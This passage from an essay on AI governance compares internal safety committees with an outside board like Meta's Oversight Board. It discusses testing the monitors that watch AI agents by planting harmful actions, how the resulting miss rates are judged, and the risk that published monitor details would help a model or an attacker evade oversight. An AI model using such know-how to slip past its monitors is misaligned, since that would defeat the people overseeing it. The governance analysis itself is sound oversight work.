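Another objection is that a checklist becomes a target. The September Hindustan Times editorial *Companies need to prove their safety measures work* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. A monitoring team that is allowed to miss at most 6 of 300 planted actions will work on whatever it missed last time. After a year, the monitor may be very good at catching planted actions but no better than before at catching anything else.

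The committee can make this less likely by having its own staff or the auditors invent new actions for each test and keep them secret. It can also look for surprises, such as faults that the monitors missed but customers or engineers found. One such fault can be more informative than a good score. These measures slow the problem but don't remove it, because any repeated test gives people some idea of what the next one will contain.

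The last objection is that a committee makes everyone feel safer than they are. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on a board, which would be especially harmful if the board can only do quick sanity checks. They also mention "ethics washing", in which ethical commitments serve mainly as public relations. In the worked decision, the engineer might hear that the committee approved the new model and stop looking closely at its code, even though the approval relied on people checking the model's results.

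A committee can counter this by publishing within the company what it did not examine, which limits it set, and who disagreed. It also needs all the evidence. The *Hindustan Times* editorial notes that auditors see only what the company allows, and that the outside investigators of OpenAI's July incident struggled to get the full data and could not question the model involved. An internal committee that accepts a management summary is in the same position. If it must decide on incomplete evidence, it should say so in the decision and restrict or delay the model accordingly.

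### An outside body with binding powers

Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos would go further and put the decision outside the company. They are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, urge frontier AI companies to consider independent bodies with:

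- funding that the company cannot take back;
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom the company can remove only for cause;
- some decisions that bind the company, and recommendations that it has to answer in public;
- published reasons for every decision.

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a large company will accept a board with binding powers. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave a post up or take it down, and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board with binding powers. Meta funds the Board through a trust several years in advance, which makes it hard to punish members for an unwelcome decision. An internal committee has no similar protection, since senior managers or directors can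 usually dissolve it.

Publishing reasons would address the false-assurance objection better than anything an internal committee can do. If the invented company had to publish that its monitors missed 11% of harmful actions at their existing settings, other developers could compare their own results, and outside researchers could question the 15% limit.

The comparison with social media is weaker in other respects, and Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that content moderation differs from AI governance. A member of the Oversight Board can read the disputed post, but someone judging a monitor needs confidential test results and the expertise to interpret them. Publishing the details could help a model or an attacker evade the monitor. Meta can restore a wrongly removed post, but nobody can recall stolen customer records. The Board can also apply existing international human rights law, while no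 equivalent rules specify what miss rate is acceptable when monitoring an agent that edits training code.

Binding decisions also don't guarantee compliance. As Schuett and colleagues explain, an outside board gets its authority from a contract. The worst legal consequence of ignoring a decision is liability for breach, which a company might accept if a competitor were about to overtake it.

The two designs could work together. An internal committee is better suited to decisions like the one about the new model, which need confidential evidence and may need revising within a month. An outside body could set the limits that the committee applies, hear appeals from members or auditors whom management has overruled, and publish its reasons with the sensitive details removed. If the outside body decided that 15% was too high a limit for any agent with access to the company's research, the committee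 would have to withdraw the new model or improve the monitors. Nobody has tried this arrangement at a frontier AI company, and the company would have to agree to it before any particular launch was at stake.
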